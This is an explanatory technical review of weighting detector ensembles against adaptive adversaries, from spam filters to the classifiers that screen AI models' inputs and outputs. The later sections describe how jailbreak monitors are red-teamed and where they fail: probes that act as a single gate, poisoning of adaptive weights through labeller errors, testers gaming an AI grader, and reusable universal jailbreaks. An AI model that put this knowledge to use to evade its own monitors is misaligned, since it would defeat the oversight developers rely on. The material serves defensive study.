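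They then trained models specifically for random choice. With five such models, accuracy under attack rose from 42.0% for a single model to 47.4%. With four, it was 46.4%, almost the same as the 46.3% that an established method achieved by combining the outputs of four models on every image. The main advantage of random choice in this comparison was that it needed only a quarter of the computation, since it ran one model per image.

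The 2026 method by Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues aims only to make the adversary send more queries before finding an evasion. It trains many classifiers on different subsets of the features and uses a random selection of these classifiers for each query. It favours features that the original classifier relies on and that small random noise doesn't disrupt, although an adversary may be able to change such features deliberately. The researchers report significantly better resistance to an adversary who sees only the verdicts, but they used synthetic data.

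An attacker can average out the randomness by repeating each query. If 80% of the possible detector selections give an item the same verdict, sending it five times and taking the most common answer reveals that verdict 94% of the time. The attack then needs five times as many queries. This is an obstacle if the operator limits queries or watches for repeated attempts, but much less of one if the attacker can easily send unlimited queries.

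## Can weights be set from accuracy under attack instead?

An operator can test each detector on items altered to evade it, and set the weights from those results instead of from ordinary data. This can greatly improve the ensemble's worst result, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary items somewhat. The improvement is certain only for the attacks the operator tried.

### Three detectors and two tactics

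Suppose an operator has three detectors and knows of two tactics adversaries use against them. The first column below gives each detector's accuracy on ordinary data. The other two columns give the share of harmful items it still catches after the adversary has altered them.

| Detector | Ordinary data | Tactic 1 | Tactic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 20% |
| C | 70% | 65% | 60% |

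The log-odds weights from ordinary data are 2.94, 1.39 and 0.85. Detector A's weight is larger than the other two combined, so the ensemble always gives A's answer. An adversary who knows this uses tactic 1, and the ensemble then catches only 10% of harmful items.

The operator could instead pick one detector at random for each item, using A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. The best probabilities are those with the highest guaranteed detection rate v, whichever tactic the adversary chooses. Finding them is a linear programme, a standard type of problem in which both the goal and the constraints are weighted sums:

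maximise v, subject to

10a + 75b + 65c ≥ v (tactic 1)

90a + 20b + 60c ≥ v (tactic 2)

a + b + c = 1, with none of them negative

The solution doesn't use B. With only A and C, the detection rate is 65 − 55a under tactic 1 and 60 + 30a under tactic 2. As a increases, the first rate falls and the second rises, so the guarantee is highest where they are equal, at a = 5/85, or about 0.06. The operator therefore uses A 6% of the time and C the other 94%, and catches 61.8% of harmful items under either tactic.

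No other probabilities can guarantee a higher catch rate. If the adversary uses tactic 1 for 35% of items and tactic 2 for the rest, A and C each catch 61.8% and B catches 39%, so every mixture of the three catches at most 61.8%. In Freund and Schapire's terms, 61.8% is the value of the game between detectors and tactics.

Detector C is the least accurate on ordinary data, but it gets most of the probability because neither tactic affects it much. As a result, accuracy on ordinary data falls from 95% to 71.5%. The next table compares this solution with simpler rules. The figures for the majority vote are based on the assumption that the detectors err independently.

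| Rule | Ordinary data | Tactic 1 | Tactic 2 | Guaranteed detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (same as log-odds weights) | 95% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Always C | 70% | 65% | 60% | 60% |
| C 94% of the time, A 6% | 71.5% | 61.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Majority vote of all three | 92.1% | 53.0% | 62.4% | 53.0% |
| Majority vote half the time, C half the time | 81% | 59% | 61% | 59% |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer relying on A, and random choice adds less than two points to the guarantee from always using C. The majority vote's guarantee is nearly nine points below the best possible, but the vote keeps almost all of the accuracy on ordinary data. Few operators would prefer the linear programme's solution to the majority vote unless they expected attacks most of the time.

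The solution also raises many false alarms. If each detector is equally accurate on harmful and harmless items, the best mixture flags 28.5% of harmless items, compared with 5% for A. A detector that flagged everything would catch 100% of harmful items under both tactics, so the linear programme would always choose it. The operator can avoid this by setting the detectors' thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate before measuring how much each catches under attack.

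### Letting an attack procedure find the items

A real adversary doesn't have to use the same tactic on every item, and may try many alterations that the operator hasn't listed. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, studied how to learn from an attack procedure without such a list. One of their methods is a version of Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority rule, which also appears in Montasser's thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023). It works as follows:

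1. Give every detector the same weight.
2. Take a labelled example and run the attack procedure on the current weighted vote. The procedure either returns an altered version that the vote gets wrong or confirms that none exists.
3. If it returns one, reduce the weight of every detector that gets the altered item wrong.
4. Continue with further examples, up to a fixed number of runs.

The procedure always attacks the current vote. If one detector dominates, the procedure searches for items that fool it, and the detector's weight falls. Ordinary reweighting lowers the weight only after real spam has got through.

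Littlestone and Warmuth's error bound also limits the number of successful attacks. With three detectors and weights that halve after each error, the procedure can fool the vote at most 2.41m + 3.8 times, where m is the number of altered items that the best detector gets wrong.

Montasser and colleagues turned a bound of this kind into a guarantee for new items. They define a classifier's robust error as the share of items for which some permitted alteration makes it wrong. With enough examples, it is very likely that

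robust error of the result ≤ 2 × (lowest robust error of any detector) + ε

Here ε is a margin the operator chooses. If the best detector's robust error is 10%, the method guarantees an error of at most about 20%. In the three-detector example, C misses 40% of items under tactic 2 alone, so the limit is at least 80%. Halving ε takes roughly four times as many labelled examples and, by the theorem's bound, about sixteen times as many runs of the attack procedure. Another of their algorithms removes the factor of two, but the bound on its number of runs grows exponentially with the number of examples.

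The guarantee depends on a perfect attack procedure, which finds a successful alteration whenever one exists. In the example, the procedure only has to try two tactics. For a spam filter, it would have to search every rewording that still sells the product. Montasser and colleagues note that a perfect procedure is generally infeasible to compute, even for simple sets of alterations, and that the attack programs used in practice sometimes miss alterations that would work.

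They also give an algorithm for imperfect attack procedures, but its guarantee covers only future attacks by the same procedure, and only if that procedure doesn't learn or adapt. An adversary who responds to the finished classifier could do much better.

When the adversary adapts, an operator can keep updating the weights after every successful attack. If one detector resists every attack, the number of successes can be very small. With five detectors, the operator could follow the majority of those that have not yet been wrong. The first success eliminates at least three detectors and the second eliminates another, which leaves only the one that never fails. This assumes that the operator learns the true label of every item that gets through, but spam and malware labels often arrive late or not at all.

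### Weights that depend on the item

The methods so far keep each detector's weight the same for every item. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, built ARHOCD, a system whose weights change from post to post. It combines five language models that they trained to recognise harmful posts: BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT.

When a post arrives, a larger language model rewrites it several times without changing its meaning. Each of the five detectors then estimates the probability that each version, including the original, is harmful. ARHOCD takes a weighted average of these probabilities and flags the post if the average exceeds a threshold. The idea is that even if an attacker finds a wording that evades detection, its paraphrases probably won't.

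The initial weights depend on how much the probabilities vary. A detector gets less weight if its estimates differ widely between versions of the same post. A version also gets less weight if the detectors disagree about it. A neural network trained on labelled posts then adjusts the weights.

The starting rule rewards consistency, even when a detector is consistently wrong. A detector that gives every version of a harmful post a 0.1 probability of being harmful would start with a high weight. Chai and colleagues avoid this problem in their derivation by assuming that all detectors give the same probability on average. The neural network can correct some of these errors, but only if its training data contain similar ones.

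The detectors and the weighting network were both trained on ordinary posts and posts altered by existing attack programs. Training alternated between the detectors and the network, with a separate set of posts for each. If the network had learned from the posts used to train the detectors, it would have overestimated how reliable the detectors are on new posts.

Chai and colleagues ran experiments on three datasets: 998 comments labelled for hate speech, 6,425 tweets about news events labelled as rumour or not (PHEME), and 10,319 posts from a white supremacist forum. They used four attack programs. DeepWordBug changes letters, TFAdjusted replaces important words with synonyms, TREPAT uses a language model to rephrase parts of the text, and ExplainDrive alters the features that most affect a classifier's decision. They kept ExplainDrive out of training to use it as a new attack.

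ARHOCD was 85.6% accurate on PHEME against the three known attacks and 82.9% accurate against the new one. The researchers compared it with 13 other defences, including spelling and wording repair, several forms of adversarial training and three ensemble methods. To make the comparison fair, they gave every defence the same five detectors and added any missing steps, such as generating several versions of a post. The defence they ranked second was 82.1% accurate against the new attack, a difference of about six tweets in a test set of 643.

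They also removed or replaced parts of ARHOCD to see how much each contributed.

| Version of ARHOCD | Accuracy, known attacks | Accuracy, new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.6% | 82.9% |
| Fixed weight for each detector | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| Training on attacks for the detectors only | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| No training on attacks | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| Best single detector (RoBERTa) | 78.9% | 69.2% |

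Combining several detectors made the largest difference, especially against the new attack. Weights that depend on the post improved on fixed weights by only about one percentage point. Lynam and Cormack similarly found that most of the improvement on recorded spam came simply from combining filters. Training the weighting network, and not just the detectors, on attacks added 1.4 points against known attacks, but its 0.4-point gain against the new one was not statistically significant.

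Chai and colleagues assume that attackers know the details of the detector, but they scored all the methods in this comparison on the same altered posts. The attacks were therefore not tailored to each method's weights. The results show that ARHOCD copes well with altered text in general, but not how it would do against an attacker who looks for posts that its weights get wrong.

In a separate experiment, they reported each system's worst result across all four attacks. The version of the five-detector ensemble they tested simply averaged the probabilities. Altered posts fooled it 19.7% of the time, compared with 24.4% for the best competing ensemble and 75.0% for undefended BERT.

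### Remaking the attack for each classifier

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) avoided the problem of shared test items when they tested SpamAssassin, because they remade the attack for each set of weights and each permitted number of changes. Their procedure produces a curve for each classifier instead of a single accuracy figure. The curves for SpamAssassin's default weights and the learned weights crossed, so an operator who expects spammers to make only one or two changes might choose different weights from one who expects twenty.

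The procedure still needs someone to decide how the adversary will attack. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) lets the attacker adapt that choice to the target. It is a platform for testing security classifiers, with 15 attacks, 8 defences and 12 detectors, three of which are ensembles. Its datasets cover network intrusions, Windows malware, encrypted traffic from Android malware and spam links on Twitter.

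The adaptive attacker combines several attack methods. After each trial, a search procedure uses the success rates so far to choose how much each method contributes to the next one. This attacker succeeded against the ensembles more than half the time, and did about 15 percentage points better than one who combined the methods equally.

Even when the adversary did not adapt, the ensembles were often no harder to evade than single models. On the network data, the HopSkipJump attack, which needs only the detector's decisions, succeeded 99.7% of the time against an ensemble of tree-based models and 96.6% of the time against a mixed ensemble. Another attack, ZOO, evaded the tree ensemble 51% of the time but a random forest only 14%.

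Zhang and colleagues also set weights from accuracy under attack, but these were weights on attacks in the training data, not on detectors. They looked for the mixture of attacks that produced a detector able to resist as many of them as possible on the same item:

score = share of items that the detector gets right in every altered version

This is stricter than average accuracy because an item counts as a failure if any attack on it succeeds. The table compares training on this mixture with two simpler methods. It shows the share of altered items that did not fool the detector, first averaged over six attacks and then for the most successful attack.

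| Attacks used in training | Network intrusions: average | Worst | Twitter spam: average | Worst | Windows malware: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks equally | 82.8% | 4.9% | 76.7% | 38.7% | 63.8% | 14.7% |
| Strongest attack on each item | 82.8% | 3.9% | 76.8% | 45.3% | 64.4% | 0.6% |
| Best mixture found | 98.6% | 98.2% | 91.2% | 82.3% | 97.0% | 91.0% |

The detector averages 82.8%, but one of the six attacks evades it 95% of the time. An adversary with access to all six would soon settle on that one.

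The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers generated their training examples with the same six attacks that they used in the test. They also report results against the adaptive attacker, but these always equal the results for the most successful single attack, so adapting gained the attacker nothing beyond the choice of that attack.

Each of the 21 results for encrypted Android traffic differs from the corresponding Twitter spam result by a whole number of percentage points. That would be extremely unlikely in separate experiments, so the Android results deserve little confidence until someone repeats them.

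Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their attacks changed the features a detector computes rather than the underlying files or traffic. Their measure of the size of a change also doesn't account for some features being much harder for an attacker to alter than others.

### Attacks that nobody has tried

The main objection to all of these methods is that a guarantee covers only the attacks used to derive it. In the three-detector example, an operator who knew only tactic 1 would choose B and expect to catch at least 75% of harmful items, but B would catch 20% if tactic 2 appeared. An operator who knew only tactic 2 would choose A and expect to catch 90%, but A would catch 10% if tactic 1 appeared.

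One reply is to keep testing and add each new tactic to the calculation. Suppose the operator uses the best mixture of A and C when a third tactic appears, against which A catches 40%, B 85% and C 5%. The mixture's detection rate falls from the guaranteed 61.8% to 7.1%. Solving the linear programme again gives probabilities of 32% for A, 44% for B, which was previously unused, and 23% for C. The new mixture guarantees a detection rate of 51.8% against all three tactics.

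Adding a tactic can never raise the guarantee, because it gives the adversary one more option. It also comes too late for the first wave of items that use the tactic, unless the operator's own testers find it before an adversary does. Chai and colleagues left one attack, ExplainDrive, out of training, which gives some idea of how large the drop might be. But ExplainDrive, like the attacks in training, rewrites text while keeping its meaning, and a real adversary might use a less similar attack.

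Another reply is to tell the testers the final weights and let them design attacks against those weights. Dbouk and Shanbhag's stronger attack on randomised image classifiers showed why this matters. In the three-detector example, the 61.8% guarantee already holds against an adversary who knows the probabilities. It fails if the adversary can find out which detector the operator will use on a particular item, because the adversary can then use tactic 1 to defeat A whenever the operator uses A.

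Operators can also report the worst result instead of the average, along with the attacks tried and the number of attempts allowed. If the worst result comes from an attack that all the detectors miss, changing the weights won't help, and the operator needs a new detector.

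## What carries over to classifiers that screen AI outputs?

Companies that run AI models also screen for harmful content with several detectors at once. In the systems that Anthropic and Google described in 2025 and 2026, the developers set the weights and thresholds in advance and keep them fixed. NVIDIA researchers proposed updating the weights with Hedge, but they did not test it against anyone trying to evade the detectors.

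An *output classifier* reads what a model produces and blocks or flags harmful content. Other classifiers read the user's request, and some read both. Most of the tests measure how well classifiers stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that lead a model to produce harmful answers it would normally refuse to give.

### Anthropic's first system

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two classifiers to Anthropic's model Claude. The input classifier reads the request before it reaches Claude. The output classifier scores the answer as Claude writes it and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Both are language models fine-tuned on synthetic examples, which another model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

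Either classifier can block an exchange, so the system follows the any-fires rule and needs no weights, but it does need thresholds that keep false alarms rare. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within fixed limits on harmless conversations. They were tuning the system on accuracy under attack, but only for attacks they already had.

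In automated tests, the guarded model refused 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of the training data, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

About 183 active participants also attacked an earlier version, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system was built, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

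This is better evidence about adaptive adversaries than a replay of recorded data, because the participants could see what the system blocked and try something else. But the version they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and the version with the 0.38% figure faced only automated attacks.

On a random sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against Claude's own safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

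### Adding a new kind of detector

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported that further testing found attacks in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. The classifier for requests and the classifier for answers both missed these attacks, so no weighting of the two would have caught them. Anthropic instead built a classifier that reads the answer together with the request.

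The new classifier increased the computation needed for screening by half, so the researchers looked for ways to reduce this. They first added a smaller classifier that sent it only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total. They then replaced the smaller classifier with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. These are the numbers the model already computes when it processes text. For one openly available model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

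Participants in paid testing programmes attacked each design. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability in the table if it produced answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Cost of screening (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
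| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large drop in compute is easy to explain, but the evidence that the last design is harder to evade is weaker. At the first design's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The guarded models also differed between tests, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions for the last two designs.

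Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the third design. Expert testers outside the programme did find such *universal* jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. Whether a testing programme finds such jailbreaks therefore depends on who takes part.

The comparison of refusal rates may also overstate the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic.

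### Nearly equal weights behind one gate

The last design in the table is a weighted ensemble. The probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

A logit is a detector's estimate of the log-odds that the exchange is harmful. The method is therefore close to Lynam and Cormack's log-odds averaging of spam filters, in which better filters have more influence even when all filters are weighted equally.

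Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing to search for the weights that let the fewest attacks through. Equal weights came close to the best for the probe and the classifier. The pair also did better than two separate classifiers, even though two classifiers take more compute to run. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers chose the weights and measured the results on the same exchanges, which makes every combination look slightly better than it is.

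With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the weight evenness is 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. That figure understates how much the system depends on the probe, because the classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe passes on. Suppose the probe normally passes on 99% of harmful exchanges, and an adversary finds a trick that reduces this to 50%. The system then catches at most 50% of them, regardless of the classifier's accuracy or weight.

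The operator can reduce this risk by having the probe pass on more exchanges, which takes more compute. At the current setting, the probe already passes on about 110 exchanges for every one that ends in a refusal. Testers attacked the probe and classifier together, so the single vulnerability they found is the best available measure of how serious the weakness is.

### Google's probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, combined a probe with a language model in a different way. The probe classifies a request as harmless or harmful when its confidence is high enough, and the language model classifies the rest. This method uses no weights, and the researchers chose the confidence thresholds on labelled data. Their findings informed the probes that Google uses in Gemini, its main AI model. Those probes check users' requests, not Gemini's answers,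 for attempts to get help with cyberattacks.

The table compares the researchers' preferred probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they instructed to classify the same requests.

| Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses short harmful requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses harmful requests inside very long texts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
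| Misses harm that emerges over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses requests that another model has disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe misses fewer known jailbreaks and the language model misses fewer disguised requests, so the two are good candidates for combining. When the probe passed about 8% of requests to the language model, the pair had a lower overall error than either alone, but the margins of error were wide and overlapped. A similar combination did better than the language model alone and cost about one fiftieth as much to run.

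If an adversary makes the probe confident that a harmful request is harmless, the request still gets past the whole system, as with Anthropic's gate. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

Their results also show that a classifier's accuracy on one kind of data can be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. A simpler probe, which averages its scores over the whole text, missed 14% of short harmful requests but 99% of harmful requests inside very long texts. Weights based on accuracy on the short requests would have given that probe far too much influence on the long texts.

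Other ensembles divide the work by type of risk. *JurEE not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) describes a set of small classifiers for a bank's chatbot, each trained to recognise one risk, such as threats or attempts to manipulate the chatbot. The operator can set a separate threshold for each risk. The classifiers were faster and more accurate than general language models on Nasrabadi's own test set. But if only one classifier covers a risk, an adversary probably has to evade only that one, so the number of classifiers is a poor measure of how hard the ensemble is to beat.

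### Hedge as a content moderator

None of these systems changes its weights in response to the traffic it sees. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that does. The NVIDIA team fine-tuned three language models to recognise unsafe content. Two were based on Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, and one on an NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters.

For each item, the system picks one of the three models with probability proportional to its weight and follows that model's verdict. A person or another AI model then provides the correct label, and Hedge updates the weights with a learning rate of 0.05.

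Labeling every item would be too expensive, so the system alternates between two phases. In a short adaptation phase, it receives labels and updates the weights. In a much longer compliance phase, the model that has done best moderates alone while staff monitor its performance.

The researchers tested the system by replaying the OpenAI moderation dataset, which contains 1,680 labelled texts, one item at a time. GPT-4 supplied the feedback. The system's performance gradually approached that of the best of the three models, as the theory predicts.

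With three models, 1,680 items and a learning rate of 0.05, Hedge's bound allows about 32 more errors than the best model makes, or about 2 percentage points. But the best model's F1 score on this dataset was only 0.77, and Llama Guard scored 0.76 before any fine-tuning. Even an ensemble that matched the best model would have done only about as well as Llama Guard alone.

### What happens if the chosen model starts to fail

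Ghosh and colleagues acknowledged that plain Hedge may stay with a failing model and adapt "very slowly". The phases can make this much worse. Suppose one model is wrong on 15% of items and another on 20%. After 1,680 labelled items, the first has made 84 fewer errors. An adversary then finds a trick that makes the first model wrong on half of all items.

With continuous labels, the failing model would lose its lead after 280 items. In an illustrative case, each adaptation phase has 100 labelled items and each compliance phase has 10,000 unlabelled ones. If the attack begins at the start of a compliance phase, the second model takes the lead only in the third adaptation phase. By then the failing model has moderated 30,000 items alone. Staff could step in sooner if they noticed the problem, but they would need reliable labels to do so.

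During a compliance phase, the ensemble is effectively a single detector. An adversary who works out which model determines the ensemble's output needs to evade only that model, and the weights do not change until the phase ends.

The researchers also tried a randomised variant, which adds a small disturbance to each weight so that the system switches models more readily. They argued that this would also make attacks harder, because an adversary would not know which model was in use. But their printed formula has no random term. At the learning rate they used for this variant, 0.26, it adds about 0.98 to every weight after every item.

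If the program follows that formula, the weights should settle at values roughly inversely proportional to the error rates. A model that is wrong 15% of the time would be used 57% of the time, and one that is wrong 20% of the time would be used 43% of the time. Like fixed share, the program would adapt quickly, but it would hardly favour the better model.

Ghosh and colleagues claimed that the system could adapt to "novel adversarial attacks". Their test doesn't support this, because the texts were fixed in advance rather than chosen in response to the weights. The researchers also tested the individual models on existing jailbreaks and found that fine-tuning made both types more resistant, but they left tests of the complete system against attackers to future work.

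### Language models as labellers

Hedge's guarantee covers errors measured against the labeller's labels. In the AEGIS experiment, the labeller, GPT-4, may have been less accurate than the models being scored. On a separate set of 100 clearly harmful prompts, GPT-4 classified 89% as harmful, while the three fine-tuned models classified 97, 98 and 100% as harmful.

When the labeller makes errors, Hedge shifts weight towards models that make the same errors. Suppose GPT-4 labels 1,000 harmful items and wrongly calls 110 of them safe. A model that catches all 1,000 appears to make 110 errors, and a model that misses the same 110 as GPT-4 appears perfect. With a learning rate of 0.05, the worse model ends with about 245 times the weight of the better one, so Hedge uses it more than 99% of the time. An adversary who finds items the labeller gets wrong can therefore change the weights without controlling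 any accounts or sending any false reports.

It is unknown whether GPT-4's errors had this effect in the AEGIS experiment, but language models have biases that could produce it. Nasrabadi lists several from earlier studies, including preferences for longer answers and for answers the model wrote itself.

Anthropic's first testing programme provides direct evidence that people exploit such biases. A language model graded the participants' results by checking each answer against a list of expected details. According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers. Some, for example, obtained answers that scored points because they were very long. The participants had a financial reason to exploit the grader. Most real attackers would not, but they would have a similar reason if the grader's labels set the weights.

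Human labels are also imperfect. The annotators who labelled the AEGIS training data agreed with each other about 74% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues created a "needs caution" category for ambiguous cases, and their two models based on Llama Guard differ only in whether they learned to treat this category as safe or unsafe. Feedback on ambiguous items therefore helps determine which policy the system applies, as well as which model is rated more accurate.

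### Updating the detectors after a new attack

An operator with only two or three detectors has little to gain by moving weight between them. Retraining the detectors is more promising. Two studies have measured how well retraining works, both for classifiers that read users' prompts.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with a few examples of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model wrote 1,000 similar attacks for each type, and the researchers used them to retrain a classifier. With only one original example per type, retraining cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by 99.6% on average. The researchers adjusted the classifier's threshold so that retraining did not increase refusals.

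Attackers usually modify a method once it stops working, so Peng and colleagues also tested a modified version of each attack. Updating the classifier cut the success rate of these versions by 93.6%. Another defence, which searched for text patterns typical of the attacks, worked well against the original attacks but much less well against the modified ones. The researchers wrote the modified attacks in advance, so the results show how well a single update generalises, but not what happens when attackers study the updated classifier and respond.

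The method also depends on someone noticing a successful jailbreak soon after it happens. Peng and colleagues assumed this was possible and used a language model to decide which attacks had succeeded.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied slower changes, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts reduced the share it missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This worked as well as retraining on human labels.

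Malware detectors that learned from their own verdicts sometimes collapsed, as DroidEvolver did. Piet and colleagues attribute their better result to the slow pace of change, which let the classifier recognise most new jailbreaks before they had drifted far. They assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not adapt to it. They also simulated part of the data by sampling jailbreaks from a public website according to how many user votes they had.

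Piet and colleagues expected self-labelling to fail on completely new attacks, so they added a second detector that doesn't learn from labels. It combines the suspicious part of a prompt with known harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained classifier, but it caught some new kinds of attack that the classifier missed. The researchers suggested using it to alert human analysts, because it raised too many false alarms to supply training labels automatically.

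### Where the comparison with spam breaks down

Spam filters often combine very different evidence, such as the wording of a message and the reputation of the server that sent it, but AI developers mostly build their detectors from similar language models. Two of the three models in AEGIS started from Llama Guard, and Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude or smaller internal models trained on the same kind of synthetic data. The correlations that Cunningham and colleagues measured are evidence that such classifiers tend to make the same errors. This suggests that one attack will often fool several of them, but the study did not measure how often an attack designed for one classifier worked on another.

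Labels are probably also harder to get. A person who receives spam may report it, but someone who tricks a model into giving harmful information has no reason to report an answer they wanted. Harmful answers are also rare, so random checks would find few. This helps explain why developers rely on synthetic examples and paid attackers. Weights chosen on such data reflect accuracy under attack, which is an advantage over ordinary spam filtering, but only for attacks like those the developers collected.

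AI companies have some control over who can test their defences. A spammer can set up a copy of SpamAssassin and test messages on it in secret, but an attacker can test Claude's probe only by sending requests to Anthropic, which can limit or close the account. In the last of Anthropic's tests, participants made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. If a company blocked every failed attempt and closed each account after 50 blocked requests, the same search would take about 4,000 accounts.

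Neither of Anthropic's studies measured the effect of closing accounts, so this calculation is only an inference. Spammers have controlled more than a million hijacked webmail accounts, so 4,000 may not stop a well-organised group. Attackers can also practise on models that anyone can download, although they can't copy a probe that reads a private model's activations.

The greatest difference is how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Dalvi and colleagues treated one false alarm as at least ten times as bad as one missed spam message. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by giving the false-alarm *rate* on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss *rate*, which has a very different effect when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, this weighting makes one missed attack as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

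Some misses are less serious. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without expert knowledge would need detailed, correct answers to many questions to carry out a complex and dangerous process. In a simple model based on their most successful participant, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to any one question. If the answers are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to ten questions is 0.6%.

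A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the same trick works on nearly every question, and other people can reuse it. The website that Piet and colleagues drew on let users upload jailbreaks and vote for the ones that worked. An average detection rate is therefore less informative for an AI model than for a spam filter. Anthropic's studies also report how long it took to find the first serious vulnerability. For the system with the probe, the participant who found that vulnerability reported 30 hours of work.
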